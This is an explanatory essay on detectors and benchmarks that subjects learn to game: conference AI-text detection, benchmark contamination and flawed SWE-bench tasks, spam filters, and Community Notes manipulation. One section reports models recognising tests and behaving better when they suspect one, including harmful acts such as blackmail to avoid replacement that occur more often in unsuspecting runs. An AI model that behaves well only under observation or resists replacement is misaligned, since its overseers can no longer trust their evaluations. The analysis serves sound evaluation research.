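A detector could identify machine-written text perfectly and still reject good papers. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, divides authors into three groups: those who do most of their own thinking and writing, those who leave both largely to AI, and those who have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. If Pangram flags nearly everyone in the last two groups and almost nobody in the first, the probability that a flagged author relied on AI for the thinking is about

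p_B / (p_B + p_C)

where p_B is the share of authors who leave both to AI and p_C the share who leave only the writing to it. With p_B at 40% and p_C at 20%, the probability is two-thirds. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, the chairs should reject a paper on the flag alone only when the probability is above two-thirds, so this case is exactly on the line. If p_C is 25%, the probability falls to 62% and they should look for more evidence.

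The chairs' policy forbids what both groups do, so by their definition Pangram would have made no mistake. The chairs argue that readers can't tell the two groups apart, and that authors who submit AI-written text leave reviewers to check it. Hullman has some sympathy with this, and thinks the flood of questionable papers is currently a bigger threat to science than discouraging people from writing with AI. But in her model, which uses percentages she invented for illustration, the case for rejection depends partly on how many authors have their own ideas and let AI write them up. That number can't be learned from any information about Pangram's accuracy.

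She also expects authors to put effort into avoiding the features detectors look for, which doesn't improve their research. Anyone who can buy access to Pangram can revise a paper until the score is low enough. A commenter on her post compares this to a protection racket, because honest authors also have a reason to pay for a check. Now that the chairs have published their cut-offs, next year's authors know what score to stay under if the rules stay the same, and that declaring some AI use raises the cut-off for outright rejection from 50% to at least 80%. That encourages honest declarations, but an author who got AI to write the whole paper could also claim to have used it only for copy-editing.

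The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave detector flags less weight for its 2026 meeting. It used detectors only to select papers and reviews for examination by its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing. ICLR said it would act on a flagged paper only if the area chairs found concrete evidence, such as invented references. An author may still avoid being flagged by disguising the style of an AI-written paper, but checking the references should not harm an honest author whose style happens to trigger the detector. This approach gives area chairs more work, which the NeurIPS chairs thought the research community should not have to bear.

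### Comparing the three detectors

| | ICML reviews | NeurIPS reviews | NeurIPS position papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector looked for | A random pair of phrases | Telltale phrases | Text that resembles AI writing |
| What subjects could know beforehand | The technique | Only what other reviewers had found | The rule on AI use |
| What the organisers published later | The method and results | No details | Settings, tests and results |
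| What stayed secret | Each paper's phrases | Most of the method | Pangram's model |
| Reported result | 795 flagged reviews | None | 178 rejected papers |

ICML's result is good evidence that a detection method can remain useful after it becomes public. It also shows that an evaluator can describe its method in detail and still offer honest subjects a very strong guarantee. The confusion at NeurIPS shows that secrecy can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Neither case shows whether secrecy would have caught more violators.

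Almost everything differed between the three cases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of publishing a detection method. Two of the detectors checked reviewers and the third checked authors, under different rules and with different penalties. NeurIPS reviewers also had several months to hear about the rejections at ICML. The position paper chairs published their settings only after authors had submitted their papers, so publication can't have affected how those authors behaved. At ICML, nobody recorded which reviewers knew about the hidden phrases, so the 506 may have been the ones who didn't know.

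A conference could run the missing experiment fairly easily by describing the hidden phrases to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how many reviews it flags in each half. If 1.5% of reviews by uninformed reviewers contained the phrases, about 3,100 reviews in each group would usually be enough to detect a rate half as high among informed reviewers. The conference would need somewhat more reviews than that because reviews by the same person tend to be alike, but ICML had 53,000. It would also need an anonymous survey like Kim and colleagues', because fewer flags could mean either that informed reviewers had stopped using chatbots or that they had learned to delete the phrases.

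## Public and private test questions for AI models

ICML could draw a new pair of phrases for every paper with almost no effort, but the questions used to test AI models are harder to replace. They come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and good tasks take experts a long time to write. High scores attract customers and investors, so developers have a strong reason to raise them.

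Publishing the questions lets anyone check that they are fair. It also puts them on the internet, where developers gather training data, so a later model may score well because it has already seen the answers. This can happen unintentionally, because it is difficult to remove every copy of a question from such a large amount of web data. A model may also recognise a published test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory emissions tests.

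### Seen questions and familiar tasks

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a 2023 example in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. All 20 were among the site's easiest. If ten successes were placed at random among the 20 problems, the chance of all ten falling on the older ones would be about 1 in 185,000.

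Contamination is usually less obvious than this. If a model can solve a share a of the questions unaided, and has memorised a share c of them at random, it will score

a + c(1 − a)

A model that can solve 60% of the test questions unaided and has memorised the answers to 20% will score 68%. It will seem clearly better than an equally capable model whose developer filtered the questions out of its training data. The two would score the same on new questions of the same kind.

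A developer can also train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the benchmark's without using any of its questions. New questions don't reveal this, because the model's score rises on the hidden questions as well as the published ones. It is gaming if the model gets better only at fixing bugs described in the benchmark's format, since the score then rises without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. A model that learns to fix bugs in general has improved, even if its developer only wanted a better score. To tell which has happened, the evaluator needs a different type of task, and keeping the old questions secret won't help.

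### Hiding the content and publishing the design

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for combining results into one score. The design is a definition of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures that ability. They propose keeping the content private, to prevent contamination, and publishing the design, so that outsiders can judge what a score means.

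They compare five tests, none of which fits the proposal perfectly. The SAT is the American college admissions test, and NIST is the US government's standards institute. The data company Scale AI runs the SEAL leaderboards, and HELM is a collection of benchmarks from Stanford.

| Test | Mostly private | Mostly public | Weakness as a model for AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Current questions | Specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Students remember little of what they see, but a computer can record everything |
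| NIST's face recognition test | Test images | Procedures, error rates and detailed reports | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
| SEAL | Questions and thresholds | Broad categories and general method | Scale AI also sells training data to developers |
| Chatbot Arena | No fixed questions, since users write new ones | Ranking method and some of the data | Developers can test many versions and publish only the best |
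| HELM | Some medical questions | Nearly everything else, including the scoring code | Developers can train on the questions |

The face recognition test protects its content best because companies submit their algorithms to NIST, which can run them without showing anyone the images. Truong and colleagues attribute trust in the test partly to NIST's lack of a commercial stake in the results. A company that copied NIST's secrecy would not automatically earn the same trust.

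If a benchmark's organisers publish how they chose its questions, readers can allow for bias in the scores even if the questions themselves stay private. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, because its organisers kept only those that five particular models had failed. Suppose models A and B can each answer half of a large pool of questions, and whether A can answer a question is unrelated to whether B can. If the organisers throw out everything A got right, A will score 0% on the remainder and B will score 50%.

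### Should the scoring rule be secret?

Truong and colleagues are less convincing about scoring. They list scoring thresholds among the things to hide, but elsewhere they say that scoring criteria and methods belong to the public design. An evaluator following their advice therefore has to decide which parts of the scoring to disclose.

If the test questions are secret, the answer key must be too, but the pass mark can be published. Suppose a safety benchmark has 200 hidden questions and awards an A for 90% or more. A developer who knows the pass mark but not the questions still has to make the model answer that kind of question well. The developer may stop working once the model reaches 90%, but the evaluator can discourage this by publishing the percentage along with the grade. If the pass mark is secret, nobody can check that the evaluator set it before seeing the results, and an evaluator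 with paying clients could be tempted to move it.

Truong and colleagues take their main evidence for hiding the scoring from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers. They argue that developers optimise for its published ranking formula. But the formula only turns votes into ratings. A developer who wants more votes needs to know what voters like, which the developer can learn from the votes. Hiding the formula also wouldn't prevent the kind of vote manipulation described earlier.

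Keeping test questions private also would not have prevented selective reporting. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest result. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. The remedy is a public rule requiring the leaderboard to list every tested version, or at least the number tested.

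Secrecy is easier to justify for the weights a benchmark gives to different skills. In Ederer and colleagues' model, workers who don't know which of two pay formulas will apply spread their effort more evenly across tasks. An evaluator could similarly announce two sets of weights, one favouring programming and one favouring medical advice, and draw one at random after developers have submitted their models. The draw would have to be public so that nobody could suspect the evaluator of choosing weights to suit a favoured developer. The secret would be more like a replaceable key than a permanently secret formula.

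### Tests that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks from 12 public software projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and has to change the code to fix it. Automatic tests then check whether the change works. The model doesn't have access to these tests during the evaluation, but they are available online.

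OpenAI had compiled the 500 tasks in 2024 from a larger set of 1,699, with three experts reviewing each one. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

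- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description didn't require. One accepted only solutions containing a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One described a single problem, but its tests also covered two others.
- The other 5.1% had various problems.

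The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A score of 80.9% leaves about 95 tasks unsolved, so the 82 flawed tasks could have caused most of the remaining failures.

The audit also found contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) to test what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original human solution or specific wording from the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

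These two problems make each other worse. A programmer who has never seen the original solution can't know that a function must be called "get_annotation", but a model that has memorized the solution can. The flawed tasks therefore reward memory more than skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Its reasoning for one of them included a setting that the task description didn't ask for, along with when the software's developers had introduced it.

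OpenAI conducted this audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had compiled itself. Because the tasks are public, anyone can read them and check the audit's examples, and other organisations have formed their own views. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If the tasks had been private, readers would have had to trust OpenAI on both the original scores and the criticism.

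SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended instead, is a clearer example of the effect of outside scrutiny. The day after the recommendation, an outside critic who had checked 100 of its public tasks warned that it was even worse. In mid-June the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249.

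The top score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved none of the 200 tasks the agents listed as broken and all 531 others would score only 72.6%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of the 200. The agents classed only about 30 of them as too easy, meaning that their tests accept incomplete solutions. The model must have passed others despite overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions. It could have done so by guessing well or by remembering the original solutions.

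### The case against private tests

Private questions have their own problems, but they would have made this kind of contamination less likely. In response to its first audit, OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks, such as its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. According to the description of a discussion event at ICLR, contamination becomes "impossible by design" if tests are never public.

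The owner of a private test may have a stake in the results. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI both evaluates models and supplies training data to their developers. Even if Scale AI never sells its test questions, its training data may resemble them, so its clients' models could score well without being better at other tasks. Truong and colleagues also mention a benchmarking organisation that drew criticism for disclosing its funding from OpenAI late. Developers that write private tests for their own models have an even more direct conflict of interest.

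Outsiders can't check private test questions for errors. Three experts checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and still missed dozens of flaws, so a private benchmark that has gone through similar checks probably contains flaws too. Its owner can hire more reviewers but has little reason to announce that past scores were wrong. Publishing a few sample questions helps only if they are typical, and readers can't tell whether they are.

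Private tests can also make access unequal, because the owner decides which models to test and when. This matters most to small, little-known developers. Public benchmarks let any researcher measure a model and study its mistakes. Wohnig and colleagues add that a private benchmark depends on its owner's continuing interest and money.

Private questions don't stay private for long if the evaluator has to send them to the developer. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so every developer whose model is tested receives the whole test, whereas a student who takes the SAT remembers only a few questions. The developer can record the questions and use them to train its next model. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator can't easily tell whether the developer has complied. If anyone can download a model, the evaluator can avoid the problem by running it on its own computers,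 as NIST can with face recognition algorithms.

### Comparing public and private scores

An evaluator can publish some questions and hide the rest. The data-science site Kaggle does this in its competitions, where entrants get feedback during development but a hidden set decides the final ranking. The public questions let outsiders look for errors, and the difference between a model's two scores can reveal contamination. If the two sets are equally difficult and only the public one has leaked, the formula given earlier can be turned round to estimate the share of public questions that the model has memorised:

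c = (public score − private score) / (1 − private score)

A model that scores 80% on the public set and 70% on the private one would have memorised about a third of the public questions.

This calculation depends on how well the two sets match. SWE-Bench Pro takes tasks from both public and private software projects. Companies' private code may be harder to work with than popular open-source code, so a lower private score wouldn't prove that a model had memorised anything. Drawing both sets at random from the same pool would remove this doubt. Even then, a developer who trained a model on the type of task would raise both scores equally, so comparing them wouldn't detect the training.

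The public and private sets may also contain the same kinds of mistakes. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and found that about 30% were broken. If the owner created the private tasks in the same way, a similar share may be broken, but outsiders can't check. An audit of a public set can at least point to possible problems in the private one, if the owner has published how it made both.

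### Models that recognise a test

A model can get a misleading score on a benchmark that measures behaviour, such as honesty, even without knowing the answers, because it may behave well when it thinks it is being tested. Meta tried to measure this, according to its April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, by having another AI model read Muse Spark's written reasoning and flag any sign that Muse Spark suspected it was in a test.

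The report's summary states that Muse Spark suspected a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal ones. The detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, which fit the accompanying table better. These averages count every benchmark equally, so they depend heavily on two versions of DeceptionBench, a public test of lying on which the figure was nearly 36%. The gap is still large when every sample counts equally, at 9.9% for public benchmarks and 1.2% for internal ones.

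Meta offers two explanations. The model may have read about the public benchmarks during training, or the internal tests may have looked more realistic. The internal tests also covered different subjects, flattery and unclear requests, which come up in ordinary conversations. A public test in which a user tells a chatbot to lie is more likely to arouse suspicion. To separate these explanations, Meta could publish a random half of an internal test and see whether a model trained later recognises that half more often.

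Muse Spark behaved better on three benchmarks, all public, when it suspected a test. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model admits that it can't answer a question, it was right 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% when it didn't. Since it was suspicious in only 8.5% of samples, this raised its overall score by at most about two percentage points. Meta warns that something else, such as the type of question, could have caused both the suspicion and the better answers. A model can also suspect a test without writing this down, so the real effect could be larger.

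The figures for the next version are more worrying. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives results for Agentic Misalignment, a published test that puts the model in charge of a fictional company's email and makes harmful acts such as blackmail the only way to protect its goals or avoid replacement. The model suspected a test in 75% of runs. It acted harmfully in 0.3% of those runs and in 4.1% of the others. The official rate across all runs was 1.1%. If the model rarely suspected a test in real use, and behaved as it did in the unsuspicious runs, its rate of harmful acts would be nearly four times the official figure.

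Models sometimes suspect they are being tested even when the questions are secret, and sometimes don't when the questions are public. On MASK, a published test of honesty, Muse Spark 1.1 was suspicious only 6.5% of the time. When the safety organisation Apollo Research ran its internal tests on the first version of Muse Spark, it found the highest rate of suspicion it had seen in any model, and the model sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning. A model that has read enough about how an organisation works may recognise a new test from its style, so hiding the questions protects a behavioural test only if they also look like real use.

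Inventing the scenario during the test may make the test harder for a model to recognize. Meta also had other AI models converse with Muse Spark 1.1, adapting their approach as they went. A judging model rated Muse Spark's awareness of being tested at 1.04 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 10. This score isn't directly comparable with the percentages above, but it suggests that a model can fail to notice that a test is artificial.

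### Sealed tests with delayed publication

Wohnig and colleagues propose to keep questions secret only while they are in use. Their prototype, PeerBench, relies on a network of validators, who write the questions and review each other's work. It uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Changing the file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. A round lasts about a month:

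1. Each validator writes a private set of questions with a scoring rule, and publishes a hash of both.
2. The validator puts the questions to the models, scores the answers, and publishes hashes of the answers too.
3. A public source of random numbers selects some of the questions. The validator reveals these, and other validators compare them with the hashes and run them again.
4. At the end of the round, the validator publishes all the questions and answers. The other validators then rate the quality of the whole set, and nobody uses those questions for scoring again.

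The hashes prove that a validator didn't swap questions after seeing the results. They don't prove that the validator kept the questions secret, and a dishonest one could show them to a developer beforehand. PeerBench limits the damage by averaging across validators, with more weight for better questions. If q is the quality rating of a set of questions and s is the model's score on it, the final score is

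(q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₙsₙ) / (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

Suppose 20 validators have equal ratings, and one of them helps a developer's model score 100% instead of 60%. The final score rises from 60% to 62%, which could still change the order of two close competitors. But the other validators may notice that one set of results looks very different, and the dishonest validator can lose their reputation and a deposit.

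The questions still pass through developers' servers, although Wohnig and colleagues would ideally run every model in a sealed environment. Using each question in only one round makes this exposure less serious. Only models released before the validators write the questions can take part, so a developer who records the questions will be too late to train on them for that round. The remaining risk is that the developer secretly changes the model during the round.

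Using new questions every month is expensive and makes progress harder to measure. If a model can solve 70% of a very large pool of questions, its score on 500 drawn at random will have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The difference between two such scores will have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a small improvement from one month to the next could easily be due to chance. Reusing some questions would ease both problems. Wohnig and colleagues would like to allow this because good questions are hard to come up with, but they leave open how to do it fairly and leave the details of the scoring system to future work.

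Publishing test questions after a delay lets outsiders find errors, but only after people have seen the scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified came 18 months after the benchmark's release, even though the tasks were public throughout and many developers cared about them. Fewer people may examine retired questions. Wohnig and colleagues suggest using them as practice material, which would at least give developers a reason to look at them closely.

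## How tuning against adversaries changes over time

PeerBench would deal with people who learn how a test works by retiring its questions after a single round. Most evaluators instead re-tune, changing a detector's parameters in response to how subjects have adapted. Subjects then adapt to the new parameters, the error rates change, and the evaluator has to re-tune again.

In the numerical example, with 100 violators among 10,000 subjects, the miss rate rose from 15.9% to 69.1% once violators knew the threshold of 2 and lowered their scores by up to 1.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 brought the miss rate back to 15.9% but flagged about 3,050 honest subjects. Few offices could check that many files, so an evaluator will usually look for a smaller change, based on the data the detector has collected so far.

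### What the records leave out

Those data are misleading, because staff normally check only the files the detector flags. With the threshold at 2, violators who would have scored between 2 and 3.5 now score just below 2. Those who score 3.5 or more can't get below 2, so they have no reason to change anything. The detector flags 31 violators and about 225 honest subjects. Staff classify all of these correctly, but the other 69 violators go into the records as honest.

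The records therefore contain 31 violators, all with scores of 3.5 or more. An evaluator who refitted the threshold to these records would raise it to 3.5, expecting to still catch every known violator and cut the number of honest people flagged from 225 to about 2. But every violator who started below 5 could get under the new threshold, and the detector would catch only about 2 in 100 violators. The detector would also look perfect in the new records, since every violator in them would score at least 5.

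Random audits like Cnaf's prevent this. If the evaluator checked 1,000 unflagged files at random, it would find about 7 violators, enough to show that the records are badly wrong. It could also look for a cluster of scores just under the threshold, like the cluster of Spanish firms that reported slightly less than 6 million euros. After violators adapt, about 55 of them score between 1.9 and 2, along with only about 59 honest subjects. Checking those files would reveal the gaming quickly, unless violators had lowered their scores further than they needed to.

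### Spam filters

Spam filtering is an early example of this cycle in computer science. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated it as a game in which a spammer finds the easiest way past a filter and the filter then adapts. They started with naive Bayes, a common type of filter that weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in other mail.

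The test data were 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In one version, the spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message. In another, the spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

| Filter | What the spammer did | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail flagged (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
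| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Used synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Used synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The adversary-aware filter works out which original spam messages the spammer would have disguised as the message in front of it. If A(x) is the spammer's best disguise for message x, the probability of seeing message x′ from a spammer is

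P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′

This also helped honest senders. A spammer would usually disguise a message that the ordinary filter catches, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

The recovery from 481 missed messages to 93 is close to a best case. The filter was given the spammer's cost for each change, and the spammer didn't expect the filter to adapt. The spammer also knew the ordinary filter perfectly, an assumption Lowd and Meek later criticised.

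When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds of added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Spammers added the words that looked most innocent, which made those words common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as innocent. Spammers then dropped them, and the filter after that treated them as innocent again. A filter that kept examples from several earlier rounds might not have reverted so quickly.

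In these later rounds, each new model learned from the previous filter's uncorrected labels. Each model performed about as well as the filter it learned from, probably because the adversary-aware filter still caught most of the spam. The ordinary filter's labels would have been useless, because after spammers added words, it flagged only two messages, both of them legitimate.

### When re-tuning settles

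Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining does settle. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it is trying to predict. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the population as it behaves when the evaluator uses them, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on case z. Retraining picks

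θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θₜ)

The new parameters are the best ones for the population that responded to the old parameters. A model is stable if this procedure returns the same parameters again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

- ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the parameters.
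- γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. A sharp curve ties the best parameters down firmly.
- β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of about 1,000. If it is 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds. A later review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), points out that the result holds even if the model makes some errors, as all fraud detectors do.

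If the population reacts too strongly, retraining may go on forever. Suppose a tax office predicts what share of returns will use a certain trick, and checks for the trick if the prediction is at least half. When it checks, nobody uses the trick, so the next year it predicts 0 and stops checking. Everybody then uses the trick, so the year after that it predicts 1. This is a version of an example Perdomo and colleagues use to show that a stable model need not exist.

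A stable model may also be a poor one. A bank that expects a borrower to default will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely and seems to confirm the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model is close to the best available one if the loss function curves sharply and the population responds only weakly to the model. The second condition fails for fraudsters who can easily change what a detector measures.

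The theorem also requires a smooth loss, and a count of errors isn't smooth. When many violators sit just below a threshold, lowering it slightly catches all of them. To see the effect in the numerical example, suppose the evaluator considers missing one violator as bad as flagging ten honest subjects. Suppose also, unrealistically, that audits reveal every violator after each round. The evaluator then picks the threshold, to one decimal place, that would have worked best in that round. Violators aim just below the previous round's threshold, and honest subjects don't react.

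| Round | Threshold | Honest subjects flagged | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 106 | 24 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 138 | 21 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 177 | 18 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 225 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 284 | 14 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 356 | 12 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 441 | 10 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 7 | 58 |

For the first seven rounds, the evaluator lowers its threshold as violators lower their scores, flagging more honest people each time. By round 8, lowering the threshold to 1.6 would flag 542 honest people. The evaluator also sees no violators between 1.7 and 3.2, because every violator who could leave that range has left, so it raises the threshold to 3.2. Most violators then stop disguising themselves, the evaluator sees their real scores, and it returns the threshold to 2.3. The cycle repeats every eight rounds, even though the evaluator has perfect information about the past.

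### Hidden tasks and what each round gives away

Developers of AI models also learn from repeated tests. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator who wants models to be good at everything that matters to society but knows only some of the relevant tasks. They are concerned with developers who train for the kinds of task in a benchmark, whether or not those developers have seen the exact questions.

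Suppose an evaluator can test mathematics and programming but has not thought to test medical advice in Swahili. If it publishes a fixed list of tasks, a developer who only wants a high score will train for the two subjects it tests. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed published list that leaves something out, there are possible circumstances in which the highest-scoring model is not the best for society.

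The evaluator can instead keep its tasks private and score the model on one drawn at random. The developer then does best by training for every task that might come up, in proportion to how likely each seems. A developer who thinks the evaluator may test medical advice in Swahili will train for that, even though no such test exists. Hiding the tasks therefore gives the developer a reason to use knowledge that the evaluator lacks.

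This resembles Ederer and colleagues' finding that hidden weights can spread a worker's effort across tasks, but here the benefit depends partly on the developer overestimating the evaluator. The model is the best possible if the developer's beliefs match what society needs, but secrecy has no benefit if the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator cares only about mathematics and programming.

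Every round of testing makes that guess easier. Suppose the evaluator scores each model on k tasks and the developer sees them afterwards. The loss after t rounds, Δₜ, is the difference in value to society between the best possible model and the one the developer builds. Truong and colleagues show that

Δₜ ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

- B is the largest difference there can be between two models' scores on the same task.
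- kt is the number of tasks the developer has seen so far.
- |F| is the number of tasks that exist, including those the evaluator doesn't know about.

The bound assumes that the developer knows every task, starts with beliefs that match what society needs, and updates them correctly. With 1,000 tasks and 10 shown per round, the loss is at most 0.19B after 5 rounds and 0.36B after 10. The loss can never be more than B, so the bound is uninformative once 4kt is larger than kt + |F|. This happens when the developer has seen more than a third of the tasks, after about 33 rounds in this example.

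The actual loss may be far below an upper limit like this. Truong and colleagues ran a simulation based on the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and let the evaluator test only four of them. In line with the theory, the loss grew every round, and faster when k was larger. But it reached only a few thousandths, while the models' average performance ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.55 on the same scale. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the loss grows than that the problem is urgent.

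Showing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores less reliable. If a model's scores on different tasks have variance σ², its average over k tasks has a variance of about σ²/k. With a standard deviation of 30 points from task to task, a score based on 10 tasks has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, which is too large to rank close competitors. With 100 tasks it falls to 3 points, but the developer sees a third of the 1,000 tasks in just over three rounds.

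The remedy is for the evaluator to find out what it has been neglecting and add it to the test. Users' reports of failures can help, as can checks for missing languages or types of reasoning. New questions about mathematics and programming would not be enough, because the developer would still know to ignore medicine. If the evaluator replaces a share ρ of its test each round with tasks from neglected areas, what the developer has learned goes out of date. Truong and colleagues suggest choosing

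k = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

as long as ρ|F| is larger than σ². With σ at 0.3, ρ at 10% and 1,000 tasks, this gives about 3 tasks per round. Replacing 40% of the test each round would raise it to about 6, so an evaluator who updates faster can afford to show more. But the formula gives noise and lost alignment equal weight, and a score based on three tasks would have a standard deviation of 17 points. Few people would trust a leaderboard like that.

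Evaluators may also add tasks more slowly than the model requires. Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues. In their simulation, the worst results came from showing many tasks and rarely updating them. They say many benchmarks do this by default.

### Re-tuning in public at Community Notes

The social network X re-tunes one of its detectors in public. Volunteers in its Community Notes programme write short notes under misleading posts and rate each other's notes. An algorithm selects the notes that everyone sees. X publishes the algorithm's code, and releases the ratings after 48 hours.

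A simple majority would be easy to manipulate with fake accounts, so the algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It estimates each rating as

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the user is, and f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which mostly corresponds to political orientation. If only one side likes a note, the term f_u × f_n accounts for its support. What remains, i_n, is high only when people across the scale find the note helpful. X normally shows a note if i_n is above 0.40, according to Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*. In the data they used, from January 2025, only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had "helpful" status.

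X has changed the system several times in response to problems:

- In 2023, notes often appeared and then vanished as more ratings came in. X made a change that it said would reduce the number of notes shown but make them more likely to last, as Social Media Today reported.
- In May 2025, it extended its checks for coordination to cover the writers of notes as well as the raters. Ratings with suspicious correlations stopped counting towards "helpful" status. X said that the system used only public data, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025).
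- In November 2025, after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly, it announced a trial of a new way to combine scores, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

The first and third changes conflict, because waiting for more ratings makes a note's status more reliable but leaves a false post uncorrected for longer.

The public code and data also let outsiders measure how easy the system is to manipulate. Selvam and colleagues, a group from Stanford and X's own team, simulated coordinated raters on real past data. Among notes that scored below the median, they could push up to 10.7% over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. They could not do this for any note that scored below −0.05, the level at which X labels a note unhelpful. They estimated that manipulating one note costs about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts with verified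 phone numbers. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, a flaw that would be hard to discover without the code.

These figures cover only the core formula. X's full system has other safeguards, which Selvam and colleagues also describe. One recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Another requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. A third looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, which makes manipulators who reuse accounts easier to find. The simulation also ignored honest users who rate a bad note once it appears, and whose ratings may remove it.

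Selvam and colleagues considered several further defences. Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest volunteers, extra steps for each rating would slow everyone down, and a higher threshold would keep good notes off the site as well as bad ones. They chose instead to compare each note's overall score with its score among raters whom X had asked for a rating. If the two differ too much, X doesn't show the note. A manipulator can still rate any note but can't decide whom X asks. If X asked 1% of users at random, the manipulator would need about 100 times as many accounts, while honest volunteers could carry on as before. X can publish this rule in full because the protection comes from X choosing the raters, much as a benefits office can announce its random audits and still be protected by them.

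X introduced this defence before the researchers published their results, so readers learned about the weakness and the repair together. Security researchers usually handle software flaws the same way. Several of the researchers work for X and had an interest in showing that the system can be fixed. But anyone can rerun the published code, so this conflict of interest is less of a problem than it would be with a secret detector.

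The manipulation that people have actually caught was much less sophisticated. Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a pro-Conservative group of five accounts that tried to protect posts from fact checks, voting against 97% of the corrective notes on them. A high proportion of the notes they targeted lost their "helpful" status. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the 2024 British election. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a conspiracy channel on Telegram that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote a note down. The note had become "helpful" about three hours after it was proposed, and lost that status about a day later. The researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

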